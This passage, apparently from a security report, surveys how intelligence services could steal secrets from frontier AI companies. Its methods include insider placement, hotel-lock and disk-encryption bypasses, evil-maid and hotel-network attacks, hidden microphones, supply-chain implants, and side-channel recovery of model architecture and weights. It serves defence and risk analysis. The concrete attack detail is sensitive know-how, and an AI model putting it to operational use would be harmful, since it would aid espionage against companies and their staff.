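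A reserve would also have to be large. Suppose a service recruits 200 students, a quarter remain willing to help, and a tenth of those get jobs at frontier companies. It ends up with five people, some of whom may work on projects that are of no use to it. The other 195 know something about the service, and any of them might talk to the authorities. A large state could tolerate these losses, but the risk of exposure would grow with every recruit.

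A reserve of trained people also affects where placement belongs on RAND's scale of attackers. The year allowed for an OC4 operation is too short to take someone through a doctorate. But spending before the operation doesn't count, so a state with such a reserve could attempt a placement at OC4, while a state without one would need the years available at OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call placement costly but highly effective. These cases show the cost, but the effectiveness is harder to judge because the known examples are mostly people who succeeded for a while.

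### What background checks catch and miss

An employer's background check compares an applicant's claims with records. It can reveal an invented degree, a hidden conviction or a job that never existed. It can also expose a false identity if it finds no trace of the applicant's childhood, old addresses or former classmates. It is much less useful against a trained candidate whose claims are true. It also cannot identify someone whom an intelligence service will recruit later, or predict that an honest new employee will start stealing files on his own three years after joining, as Linwei Ding did.

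Government security clearances go further, with questions about foreign contacts, travel and money, and sometimes a polygraph (lie detector) test. Mak and Chung both held clearances. The judge in Mak's case said that he had lied on his immigration and clearance forms, according to 6abc's *Engineer gets 24.5 years in prison*, but the clearance process had not caught the lies in time. Montes obtained her clearance after Cuba had recruited her, then passed a routine reinvestigation in 1991 and a polygraph in 1994.

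Klingberg passed a polygraph too. Because he came from Poland, his questioners assumed he was working for Polish intelligence and asked him about that, so he could truthfully say no. A better question might have caught him, but polygraphs are unreliable even with good questions.

Hiring checks caught none of these people. Chung's name was in Mak's address books, a double agent led Shin Bet to Klingberg, and Dutch intelligence identified Cherkasov. The FBI knew that Cuba had a source in the American government before it identified the source as Montes. A company can rarely obtain such leads itself and usually depends on a government to share them. However, these cases don't show how many people the checks stopped, since applicants who fail one seldom appear in histories of espionage.

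Old suspicions can become useful years later. In 1996 a DIA investigator interviewed Montes after a colleague raised concerns about her, but he found no reason to act. When he heard in 2000 that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban source, he remembered her. The Department of Defense Inspector General later recommended that the department keep counterintelligence polygraph charts for at least 35 years, which would cover most of a career and let investigators re-examine an old result when they learn something new.

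Ancestry is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Montes was an American citizen from a Puerto Rican family, so looking for people with Cuban roots would have missed her. Victor Shih, a China specialist at the University of California San Diego, told Winton and Jarvie that companies need protections that apply regardless of race or nationality. He warned that a witch hunt could drive innocent scientists to China, where they would help develop competing technology.

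## Devices copied or altered while their owners travel

An intelligence service with nobody inside a company can wait for an employee to travel. Guards, locked doors and a monitored network protect a laptop at the office, but in a foreign country the host state controls most of the laptop's surroundings. Border officials can ask the traveller to unlock it, hotel staff can open the room, and local telephone companies carry the traffic. The host country's law determines whether any of this is legal and what happens to a visitor who refuses. The employer will probably learn of an incident only if the employee notices it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count travel and conference venues among the places where physical security is weaker than in a controlled building.

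An intelligence service operating abroad lacks the host government's powers, so it has to enter the room secretly or break into the hotel's network. Local counterintelligence may catch it, as happened to the GRU team in The Hague.

Officials or spies can inspect a device at the border, copy it in a hotel room, alter it to send them information later, or attack it over the hotel's network. The data they can get depends partly on disk encryption, which makes stored data unreadable without a key. The key is usually in a laptop's memory when the laptop is locked or asleep, but not when it is off. The table covers devices with an encrypted disk and no unpatched software flaws.

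| | Off | Locked or asleep | Unlocked and running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border inspection | Nothing readable unless the owner gives the password | Sometimes more, with specialist tools | Everything the owner can open |
| Copying in a room | A scrambled copy | Possibly the disk key, and with it the files | All files and open accounts |
| Altering in a room | A hidden change that captures the next password | Much the same | Spyware that starts work at once |
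| Attack over the hotel network | Nothing | Little | Whatever a fake update or login page can capture |

### At the border

Officials need no secrecy or technical skill if the traveller unlocks the device for them. Two sets of rules that took effect on 1 July 2024 set out how officers of China's Ministry of State Security may inspect phones and laptops during counterespionage work. The officers already had this power under a law revised in 2023. The head of a state security office at city level or above must approve an inspection, and officers normally present a written notice. In an emergency, they can inspect a device on the spot after showing identification. The ministry rejected claims that it would check every arriving traveller's phone, and said the rules concerned people and organisations linked to espionage. But the ministry decides who is linked to espionage, and its officers can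 use the power in a hotel as well as at an airport.

US Customs and Border Protection searched about 47,000 devices in the 2024 financial year, when there were more than 400 million arrivals. Its 2018 directive let officers look through a device by hand without suspicion. To connect equipment that copies or analyses the contents, they needed a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a legal violation or a national security concern. The directive also limited them to what was stored on the device, so travellers who carry less data expose less. An American who refuses to give a password may lose the device for a while but can still enter the country, whereas a foreign visitor who refuses may be turned away. American courts disagree about how far such searches can go without a warrant.

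Encryption can protect data even after officials have taken a device. In August 2013 British police held David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, for almost nine hours at Heathrow airport and took devices carrying intelligence documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. A police officer later told the High Court that investigators had got into only about a third of the data, because encryption made the material extremely hard to reach. Miranda had also been carrying a written password for one of the files, so encryption gave that file little protection.

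An inspection at least alerts the owner. A company that hears about it the same day can cancel the employee's logins and keep the device off its network.

### Getting into the room

A host state may need only the hotel's cooperation to enter a guest's room. Other intruders could exploit flaws in electronic locks. Two researchers at the security company F-Secure began studying such locks after someone took a fellow researcher's laptop from a locked hotel room during a conference in Berlin. Neither the door nor the lock's records showed any sign of an intruder, and the hotel dismissed the complaint. F-Secure's *Researchers Find Way to Create Master Keys to Hotels* describes how, after more than ten years of occasional work, the two could turn an old key card from a hotel into a master key for that building. The lock's manufacturer, Assa Abloy, issued a software update.

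A different group disclosed a flaw in Saflok locks in March 2024. It affected more than three million locks in 131 countries, according to Security Management's *Security Vulnerability Allows Intruders to Unlock Hotel Rooms Using Forged Keycards*. The group had told the manufacturer, dormakaba, in September 2022, but hotels had updated or replaced only 36% of the locks by the time of the disclosure. A forged card could also unlock the deadbolt, and the lock's records might then show the wrong card or member of staff as having opened the door.

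dormakaba says in *Saflok systems* that it knows of no reported case of anyone exploiting the flaw, and F-Secure knew of no break-ins using its own method. This is only mild reassurance, since a break-in that leaves no trace is seldom reported. The owner in Berlin, whose complaint was dismissed, knew that something had happened because the laptop was gone, and would have had no reason to complain if the intruder had copied it and left it on the desk.

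### Copying a laptop

The best-known allegation of copying concerns Carlos Gutierrez, then the US commerce secretary, who visited Beijing for trade talks in December 2007. Unnamed people told the Associated Press that someone was believed to have copied a laptop left unattended during the trip. CBS News' *Chinese May Have Hacked U.S. Laptop*, which carried the story in May 2008, said investigators were examining whether Chinese officials had used the contents to try to break into the Commerce Department's computers. Officials said a government emergency team had rushed to the department at least three times since the trip to deal with serious break-in attempts.

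A Homeland Security spokesman said there was "nothing to substantiate an actual compromise". He said the team had visited eight times, but never about laptops or the Beijing trip. ABC News' *China denies hacking U.S. government computer* reports that China said it knew nothing about the laptop. A separate National Journal account, which Nextgov's *China Hacks Commerce Secretary's Laptop?* (2008) excerpts, mentions spyware, which would mean that someone had altered a device as well as copying it. Neither account offered evidence that an outsider could check. The accusation is plausible, and Gutierrez confirmed an investigation, but it remains unproven.

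With the right equipment, an intruder can copy a laptop's drive in minutes. If the disk is encrypted and the laptop is off, he can't read the copy, but he can keep it in case he later gets the password. Encryption isn't an obstacle if the owner cooperates, as Xu Yanjun hoped the GE engineer would.

A laptop that is locked or asleep is more exposed than one that is switched off, because its memory can still hold the keys to its encrypted disk. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) reports tests on computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal temperatures, data took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to disappear completely from memory after the power went off, whereas most security experts had assumed it was lost almost immediately. When the chips were cooled to about −50°C, less than 1% of the data had typically decayed after ten minutes. That left time to read the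 memory, either by restarting the machine or by moving the chips to another computer, and recover the disk keys. The method defeated three widely used encryption products, BitLocker, FileVault and TrueCrypt.

Manufacturers have since made such attacks harder. *SmmPack* (2024) notes that most systems now wipe their memory when they restart after an improper shutdown, although in 2018 F-Secure researchers showed that they could disable this on laptops they tested. Newer memory chips are also less vulnerable to removal than those of the 2000s, according to *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025), but scrambling the contents of memory has not been an effective defence. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, still treats the threat as current and also covers malicious accessories that read memory without going through the processor. Modern computers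 have a hardware filter to restrict what accessories can read, but researchers have found ways around it. Fully shutting a laptop down, instead of closing the lid, prevents most of these attacks.

Shutting down gives less protection on many Windows laptops. By default, BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, gets its key automatically from a security chip when the computer starts, before anyone types a password. Halderman and colleagues warned in 2008 that this could expose a stolen laptop even if it was off. In May 2026 an anonymous researcher published YellowKey, which opened default Windows 11 drives within seconds for anyone holding the machine (Ars Technica, *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections*, 2026). The security company Eclypsium (2026) says YellowKey needed only a USB stick and Microsoft's own recovery tools.

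Microsoft patched YellowKey in June, but similar flaws keep appearing. Researchers at Intrinsec found a way around the fixes Microsoft released in 2025 for attacks through the same recovery system, according to heise online's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment*. In July 2026 Microsoft fixed another bypass, which it had not seen anyone use (The CyberSec Guru, *Windows BitLocker Zero-Day Allows Physical Bypass of Disk Encryption*). For high-risk devices, Microsoft recommends a PIN that the owner types before the disk unlocks, Notebookcheck reports. YellowKey's creator claims to have an unpublished version that defeats the PIN as well. A PIN is still worth having because it blocks the published attack, but a traveller who hasn't installed recent updates should not count on encryption.

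### Altering a laptop and giving it back

An intruder who cannot read a laptop's encrypted disk can alter the laptop and wait for the owner to unlock it. In 2009 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska called this the "evil maid" attack, after someone who can enter a hotel room every day. The program that asks for the disk password has to stay unencrypted, because the computer must run it before it has the key. Rutkowska demonstrated an attack on TrueCrypt disk encryption that altered this program to record the password. On a second visit, the intruder could collect the password and read the disk.

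Secure boot, now standard on most laptops, checks that startup software carries a trusted digital signature before running it. It should stop a crude change like Rutkowska's. It does not prevent copying, protect against flaws in software that Microsoft signed, or detect a small recording device wired to the keyboard. That kind of tampering can also happen while equipment is being shipped.

Some travellers put seals or patterned nail polish over the screws of a laptop and photograph them before leaving it unattended. A broken seal suggests that someone opened the case, but not what they did inside. Tampering can also leave the seals intact, because an intruder may work through an ordinary port. If the seals or polish no longer match the photographs, the safest course is to stop using the laptop, though this is hard when the traveller needs it for a presentation that morning.

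The most consequential reported case preceded an Israeli airstrike in September 2007 that destroyed a building at Al Kibar, Syria, which Israel had identified as a secret nuclear reactor. Salon's *How Israel destroyed Syria's Al Kibar nuclear reactor* (2009), a reprinted investigation by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, says that a senior Syrian official left his laptop in a hotel room in Kensington, London, in late 2006. According to the article, Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, installed a program on it that secretly stole data, and the drive held construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs of the site. Schneier's *Mossad Hacked Syrian Official's Computer* links the story to the evil maid attack, in which someone with brief access to a computer can defeat its encryption.

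Other accounts disagree about where and when the operation took place. Ynetnews' *The long road to Syria* also describes a London hotel, but in July 2007. Makovsky (2012) spoke to about two dozen Israeli and American officials for *The Silent Strike*. He places the operation in March 2007 at the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and says the team extracted the information in less than an hour. Middle East Eye's *Why Israel struck a Syrian nuclear reactor a decade ago* says Othman left a digital device in a Vienna hotel room. July looks too late for the discovery of the reactor, because Makovsky says Israel began telling the Americans about it in April.

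The evidence that the photographs are genuine is much stronger than the evidence for how Israel got them. American analysts compared them with satellite images and judged them genuine. In all the accounts, the material came from a Syrian official's device, left unattended in a European city. The accounts don't establish whether anyone altered the device or just copied it, so the case is weak support for claims about a particular technique.

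### DarkHotel

An attack over a hotel's network reaches a laptop while the owner is using it, when disk encryption no longer protects the files. Kaspersky's *The Darkhotel APT* (2014) describes a group that did this to travelling executives for years. When a chosen guest connected to the hotel's internet, the login page offered an update to a familiar program, such as Adobe Flash. The download contained the real program and a hidden one that helped the attackers decide whether the victim was important enough for more advanced spying tools, including one that recorded keystrokes.

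The attackers knew their targets' names, room numbers and expected arrival and departure times. Guests had to log in with their surname and room number, but only a few received the false update. When Kaspersky's researchers took decoy computers to the same hotels, the computers were not attacked. Kaspersky considered this inconclusive but thought it suggested misuse of check-in records. The attackers deleted their tools from the hotel's network after the target left, but investigators found traces of a couple of incidents from late 2013 and early 2014.

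The evidence here is stronger than in the Gutierrez or Syrian cases because investigators had the malicious software and data from the attackers' servers. According to Kaspersky, the hotel activity was heaviest from August 2010 to 2013, and the targets included chief executives and senior research staff. Kaspersky counted thousands of infections since 2008, but many came from files the group spread indiscriminately on sharing sites, not from attacks on hotel guests. Korean text in the software is a clue to who wrote it but does not establish which government, if any, they worked for.

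The group also forged digital signatures by cracking weak encryption keys, so its programs could appear to come from a trusted company. Travellers are safer if they refuse any update offered on a hotel login page and update their software at home instead. A phone's mobile connection avoids the hotel's network but still goes through the host country's telephone companies. An encrypted connection to the employer protects traffic only once it starts, and guests usually have to get past the hotel's login page first.

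Hotels have remained useful to spies. In 2022 the security company Trellix reported a campaign against luxury hotels in Macau, including some due to host international conferences, and attributed it with moderate confidence to DarkHotel. The attackers sent malicious emails to hotel staff, so guests could not have prevented the first step.

### What travellers leave at home

A clean travel device is a laptop or phone that carries only what the trip requires. The employer lends it out, gives it an account with limited access, and wipes or discards it afterwards. By 2008 the Department of Homeland Security was already routinely giving officials sanitised laptops for foreign trips, and Joel Brenner, then a senior US counterintelligence official, recommended throwaway phones for business travellers to China. In a speech reported by CBS News, he said the more serious danger was malicious software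 that came home on the device and reached the company's server when the owner checked email.

Lending a traveler a clean laptop protects only the data they don't access from it. A researcher who logs in to the company's code repository from a hotel gives the borrowed laptop the same access as the one left at home. The employer therefore has to block that access for the length of the trip rather than rely on employees not to log in.

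Governments now take precautions against countries they used to trust. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the European Commission was giving some staff basic laptops and disposable phones for visits to the United States. The Commission confirmed that it had updated its travel advice but denied telling staff to use disposable phones.

*The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage over China. According to the report, there was no general ban, but those who went had to describe their plans beforehand and report afterwards whom they had met. Travelling with a clean laptop cannot replace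 this precaution, because leading researchers carry most of what they know in their heads.

### What a conference trip exposes

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company takes an ordinary work laptop to a conference abroad. The public programme shows who is speaking and on which day, and many participants stay in the hotels the organisers recommend. A hostile intelligence service therefore starts with much of the information that the DarkHotel attackers seem to have needed hotel records to get.

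A travelling researcher's laptop is unlikely to contain a frontier model's weights, but it may well contain code, experimental results and months of messages, which are enough to reveal valuable algorithmic insights. It may also hold logins that work for hours or days without another password. If someone copies the laptop, the company loses only what was on it at the time. Altering it is potentially much more damaging, because it can keep supplying information after the researcher returns. Security staff also have more chances to notice an alteration, because the implant has to send the data it collects somewhere.

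None of these cases involved an AI researcher. Breaking into rooms abroad is risky for an intelligence service, so most conference guests probably have little to fear. The danger is greater for someone who leads a sensitive project and travels to a state that wants the results. If that person takes a clean laptop and has no access to internal systems, they might expose some slides, recent email and a list of contacts. The phone is harder to replace, because people need it to approve logins and stay in touch with their families, and many will take their own.

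Securing devices doesn't stop a researcher from explaining the work over dinner. RAND pointed out in 2024 that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to carry out in their head, and that many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose restricting researchers' travel only at the two highest of their five security levels, which are meant to withstand state operations. A company below those levels would still send its people to conferences, and lending them a laptop is a cheap way to limit what they can lose there.

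## Listening devices, leaking signals and implants in buildings

An AI company that keeps its secrets off travelling laptops still needs buildings where the people who know those secrets can meet and its chips can run. An intelligence service can collect information from these buildings by hiding a device, usually a microphone, in a room. It can also stay outside and pick up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, or alter equipment before delivery so that the company installs the implant itself.

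A hidden microphone picks up conversations that nobody writes down, but someone has to get it into the room and get the recordings out. Intercepting signals that leak from equipment doesn't require entering the building, but the signals fade with distance and usually reveal only what a machine is processing. A machine altered in transit can stay in a guarded room for years, but the intelligence service has to know where it is going and be able to reach it on the way.

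### A microphone with no battery

An ordinary bug records sound or transmits it by radio. Both kinds need power, and a radio scan of the room may detect a transmitter. Soviet engineers avoided both problems with a bug hidden in a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Soviet schoolchildren gave the carving to the American ambassador on 4 August 1945, and it hung in his Moscow residence until 1952, according to *Learning from the Enemy*, a National Security Agency (NSA) history (Maneki, 2012).

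Inside the carving was a cylinder about 20 mm across, attached to a short antenna. Brooker and Gomez, two engineers who analysed the design, describe tiny holes beneath the eagle's beak that let in sound. When the Soviets wanted to listen, they beamed a radio signal at the building, and the antenna reflected part of it. One face of the cylinder was a thin diaphragm that vibrated when anyone spoke. Griffiths explains that this changed the cylinder's capacitance, its ability to store electric charge, which altered the reflected signal. A receiver outside could turn the variations back into speech.

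The bug had no battery, so it could work indefinitely, and when the beam was off it transmitted nothing that a search team could detect. But the Soviets had to switch the beam on to listen. According to Griffiths (2022), a British radio operator happened to hear American conversations on a Soviet Air Force channel in 1951. Technicians found the device the next year. George Kennan, then the ambassador, recalled in his memoirs that he dictated an old diplomatic document aloud while they searched, so that the Soviets would have something to listen to.

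Builders can hide a microphone in a building more thoroughly than a spy can hide one in a gift. In 2004 Australia and Timor-Leste were negotiating over the oil and gas beneath the sea between them. A former officer of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, known publicly as Witness K, later alleged that the service had bugged Timor-Leste's cabinet offices while its team posed as workers on an Australian aid project. Such microphones could have revealed how far the ministers were prepared to compromise, which they had little reason to write down.

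Australia has never confirmed the operation. In 2013 Timor-Leste challenged the resulting treaty in arbitration, and Australian officers searched the home of Witness K and the office of his lawyer, Bernard Collaery. Witness K pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to reveal secret information about the service and received a three-month suspended sentence. The government dropped its case against Collaery in 2022. No court has publicly found that the bugging took place, but the prosecutions make the allegation more believable, because a government has little reason to prosecute people over an operation it never carried out. Timor-Leste seems to have learned of the bugging from an insider rather than from a search of the walls. An AI company that is quickly fitting out new offices also lets in many builders it barely knows.

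### The recorder at OpenAI

The device that OpenAI found in 2026 was much easier to spot. Staff found it around 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI believed someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The device's contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

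The accused is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the complaint also alleges that he used a workplace software tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet, identity card and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

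OpenAI found the recorder behind the television on 30 September, so it cannot be the device that, according to some reports, he was filmed planting on 5 October. The Justice Department's dates are more plausible, and they suggest how a simple recorder can expose its owner. Someone has to come back for a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it, and by then the company may be watching.

Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, reports that OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated" and used its own AI models to identify it. The description is generous, since the device was a $14 hobbyist's board wrapped in toilet paper. The crude hiding place may suggest an amateur working alone, but an intelligence service could also choose cheap parts that can't be traced to whoever supplied them. A good engineer could assemble these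 parts without an intelligence service's help.

In later filings, prosecutors allege a much larger operation. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government. They also allegedly found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The outlet is a small local site, but it quotes the prosecutors' filing directly. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's quick discovery of one recorder is not very reassuring, because the company had missed many earlier recordings.

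Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The offence carries up to five years in prison and applies regardless of who was meant to receive the recordings. He faces no espionage charge. In October the US government had not said whether it thought he was acting alone or for a foreign state, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). But the Justice Department section that prosecutes spies was helping with the case.

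The alleged links to Saudi Arabia come mainly from arguments over whether Alfozan would flee. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family and exchanged messages with the Saudi communications ministry. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that the royal was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning he agreed. The Saudi consulate offered to help fund his bail. A job offer could give someone a motive to collect secrets, but companies and governments routinely recruit AI engineers. None of these contacts shows that anyone asked him to record a meeting.

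Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October, but on 24 November he allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The day after Tse allowed the release, they asked for Alfozan to be returned to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives the hearing date as 3 December. Alfozan is presumed innocent, and prosecutors have not publicly accused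 the Saudi government of ordering or receiving the recordings.

### Typewriters that reported what people typed

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found an advanced Soviet implant in its embassy equipment. Crypto Museum, an online archive of cipher machines and spy equipment, identifies the country as France and the equipment as a teleprinter in Moscow. The NSA assumed that the Soviets had done the same to the Americans. President Reagan approved a search, Project GUNMAN, in February 1984. The NSA flew about ten tons of replacement equipment to the Moscow embassy, where most staff thought they were getting an upgrade, and brought the old machines home to examine them out of Soviet reach.

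About 25 people then inspected and X-rayed the equipment at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained implants. Further searches found seven more in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16.

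A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the ribbon. Metal arms control the ball, moving in a different combination for each character. The Soviets had fitted arms with magnetic tips, so that sensors in the bar could detect which ones moved. The implant stored up to eight characters, then sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst. It missed spaces and hyphens, which did not move the ball, and some letters were ambiguous. The NSA's analysts nevertheless worked out how the Soviets could probably recover the text. Encrypting a message afterwards gave no protection, because the implant had already captured the typing.

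The first of these typewriters reached Moscow in October 1976, so the implants escaped detection for almost eight years. The Soviets could switch the implants off when inspectors came, and had hidden their signals among television broadcasts. American inspectors also used some equipment from the 1950s, which was too slow to recognise the implants' short bursts. A technician who X-rayed some typewriters in 1978 might have found the implants, but he checked only the parts connected with the power supply, and the implants then ran on batteries.

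Maneki concludes that Soviet intelligence most likely altered the typewriters while Soviet customs held them. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour for each, and there was no sign that any American helped. The FBI could not determine who had used the machines because the State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years. The NSA therefore knew very little about which secrets the implants had captured, although it knew in detail how they worked.

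### Interception in transit, and a disputed chip

The NSA has also altered equipment on its way to foreign buyers. An internal document from 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and Glenn Greenwald published in his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*, describes how NSA staff intercepted servers and routers, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. Photographs show people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Cisco said it had not taken part and complained to President Obama. The document is strong evidence that the NSA used this method, because the agency wrote it for its own staff, but it is poor evidence of how often.

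In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. According to the article, which cited 17 unnamed people, the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and American and British cybersecurity agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its central claim in a second investigation, published in 2021.

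In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that such an attack is possible by altering a Cisco firewall with a $2 chip and about $200 of equipment. But nobody has publicly produced a Supermicro board with a spy chip on it, although the story said many companies had such boards, and any of them could have had one X-rayed. A company that found a chip might have kept quiet for commercial or legal reasons, but it is much less likely that all of them did for eight years. The claim remains an accusation, and the evidence for it is weak compared with the evidence for the bugged typewriters, which the NSA took apart and kept.

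### Signals that nobody meant to send

Electronic equipment can leak information without an implant. A changing electric current produces radio waves, and if the current varies with the data, the waves will too. Unintended signals that reveal what a machine is processing are called emanations, and they can be electromagnetic, acoustic or optical. TEMPEST is the American code name for the problem and the measures against it.

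The NSA's internal history *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, written in 1972 and declassified in 2007, traces the discovery that encryption machines leak readable signals to 1943, when a Bell Telephone researcher was testing a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages. He noticed that an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory spiked each time the machine advanced a step, and found that the spikes revealed the original text. The Army was sceptical, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment about 80 feet from a military code room in New York. They recorded signals for an hour and recovered roughly 75% of the text within about four hours. The Army found Bell's shielded machine too awkward to use and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. Interest faded after the war, and the CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951.

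Screens leak in a similar way. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an adapted television could display the contents of a computer screen in another building. In 2004 Markus Kuhn of Cambridge University read text from a laptop ten metres away through office walls. In 2024 researchers in Uruguay used machine learning to clean up images recovered from the emissions of a video cable, which reduced the share of misread characters by more than 60 percentage points. An eavesdropper using these methods can see only the code on the screen at the time, not the rest of the repository.

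*Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes how researchers made ordinary audio equipment behave rather like the Great Seal bug. They aimed a radio signal at the equipment and recovered speech from the signals that came back. Their default setup worked at up to six metres. With a $415 amplifier, they recovered audible speech from two consumer products at up to 30 metres. In their model, the range grows with the square root of the injected voltage, so doubling the range takes four times the voltage. A stronger injected signal is also easier for the target to detect.

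### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

An attacker who can measure a chip's emissions may be able to work out the AI model running on it. One approach is to guess the model's weights one at a time. The attacker feeds the model known inputs, calculates how the chip's power use should vary for each possible value of a weight, and compares these predictions with the measurements. The value that matches best is probably correct.

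*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes BarraCUDA, an earlier attack of this kind that recovered weights from an image-recognition model on a graphics chip. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extended the method to Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the computation in modern AI. They placed a probe at the surface of a small Nvidia chip and connected the probe to an amplifier and a fast oscilloscope. In a second test, which they describe as exploratory, they ran a language model on a desktop graphics card and detected leakage from a metre away, through glass.

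Other experiments have tried to recover a model's architecture. In TPUXtract, researchers at North Carolina State University put a probe on top of a small Google AI chip and compared the chip's signals with those from an identical device they controlled. Xiao, Feng and colleagues report in *Peering Inside the Black Box* that another attack, ModelSpy, can extract a complete architecture from several metres away, even through walls. According to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), ModelSpy has a range of up to six metres and uses an antenna small enough to hide in a bag. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* puts its best accuracy in reconstructing the layers at 97.6%.

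| Experiment | Distance | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUXtract | Probe on the chip | Architecture and layer details | Weights |
| BarraCUDA | Probe at the chip | Weights of an image model's layers | A large language model |
| Kraken, small chip | Probe at the chip | Weights of a two-layer image model | A large language model |
| Kraken, graphics card | 1 metre, through glass | Signs of a language model's settings and weights | A complete, usable model |
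| ModelSpy | Up to 6 metres, through walls | Architecture | Weights |

No experiment has yet recovered a model's weights from a distance. Those that recovered weights required a probe at the chip, while the longest-range attack recovered only the model's structure. Larger models would also be harder to recover. The image model in Kraken had two layers with 32 small filters in each, or roughly ten thousand weights in a standard design. A model with a trillion weights has about a hundred million times as many. A company also spreads a frontier model over many chips in a hall full of identical ones, where an antenna would pick up all their signals mixed together.

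Someone who can hold a probe against a chip in a guarded data centre probably has easier ways to steal from it. Stealing a model's architecture is more plausible, but the architecture is worth much less than the weights. The experiments matter most for chips outside a company's guarded buildings. Horvath and colleagues note that a customised version of a freely available model may differ from the original in only a small share of its weights, so a thief would need to recover only those. Mehmet Sencan of the nonprofit Atlas Computing told Gizmodo (*How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*) that anyone running models on servers without physical security should assume that an attacker can extract the models' architecture. A company that installs its model on a customer's premises therefore depends on the customer's locks and guards as well as its own.

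## How a person on site opens the way for a cyber operation

A person on site can create a connection that hackers then use from another continent, whereas a hidden microphone or antenna collects only what comes within its range. A few minutes beside a machine can give the hackers months of access to a network. The person can carry malware across an air gap, provide a login or a computer that the network already trusts, or bring a radio close enough to reach the building's Wi-Fi. Someone who understands the target's work can also tell the hackers which files matter.

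### Who carried Stuxnet into Natanz

An air-gapped network is disconnected from the internet and from other networks. Hackers can't send a file to a computer on it, so somebody has to carry the file in, knowingly or not, usually on a USB stick or a laptop.

Stuxnet, the best-known program to cross an air gap, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has admitted this. Stuxnet took over the Siemens controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The earliest known version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. Later versions changed the machines' speed while showing the operators normal readings. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, thought Stuxnet might explain why Iran replaced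 about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

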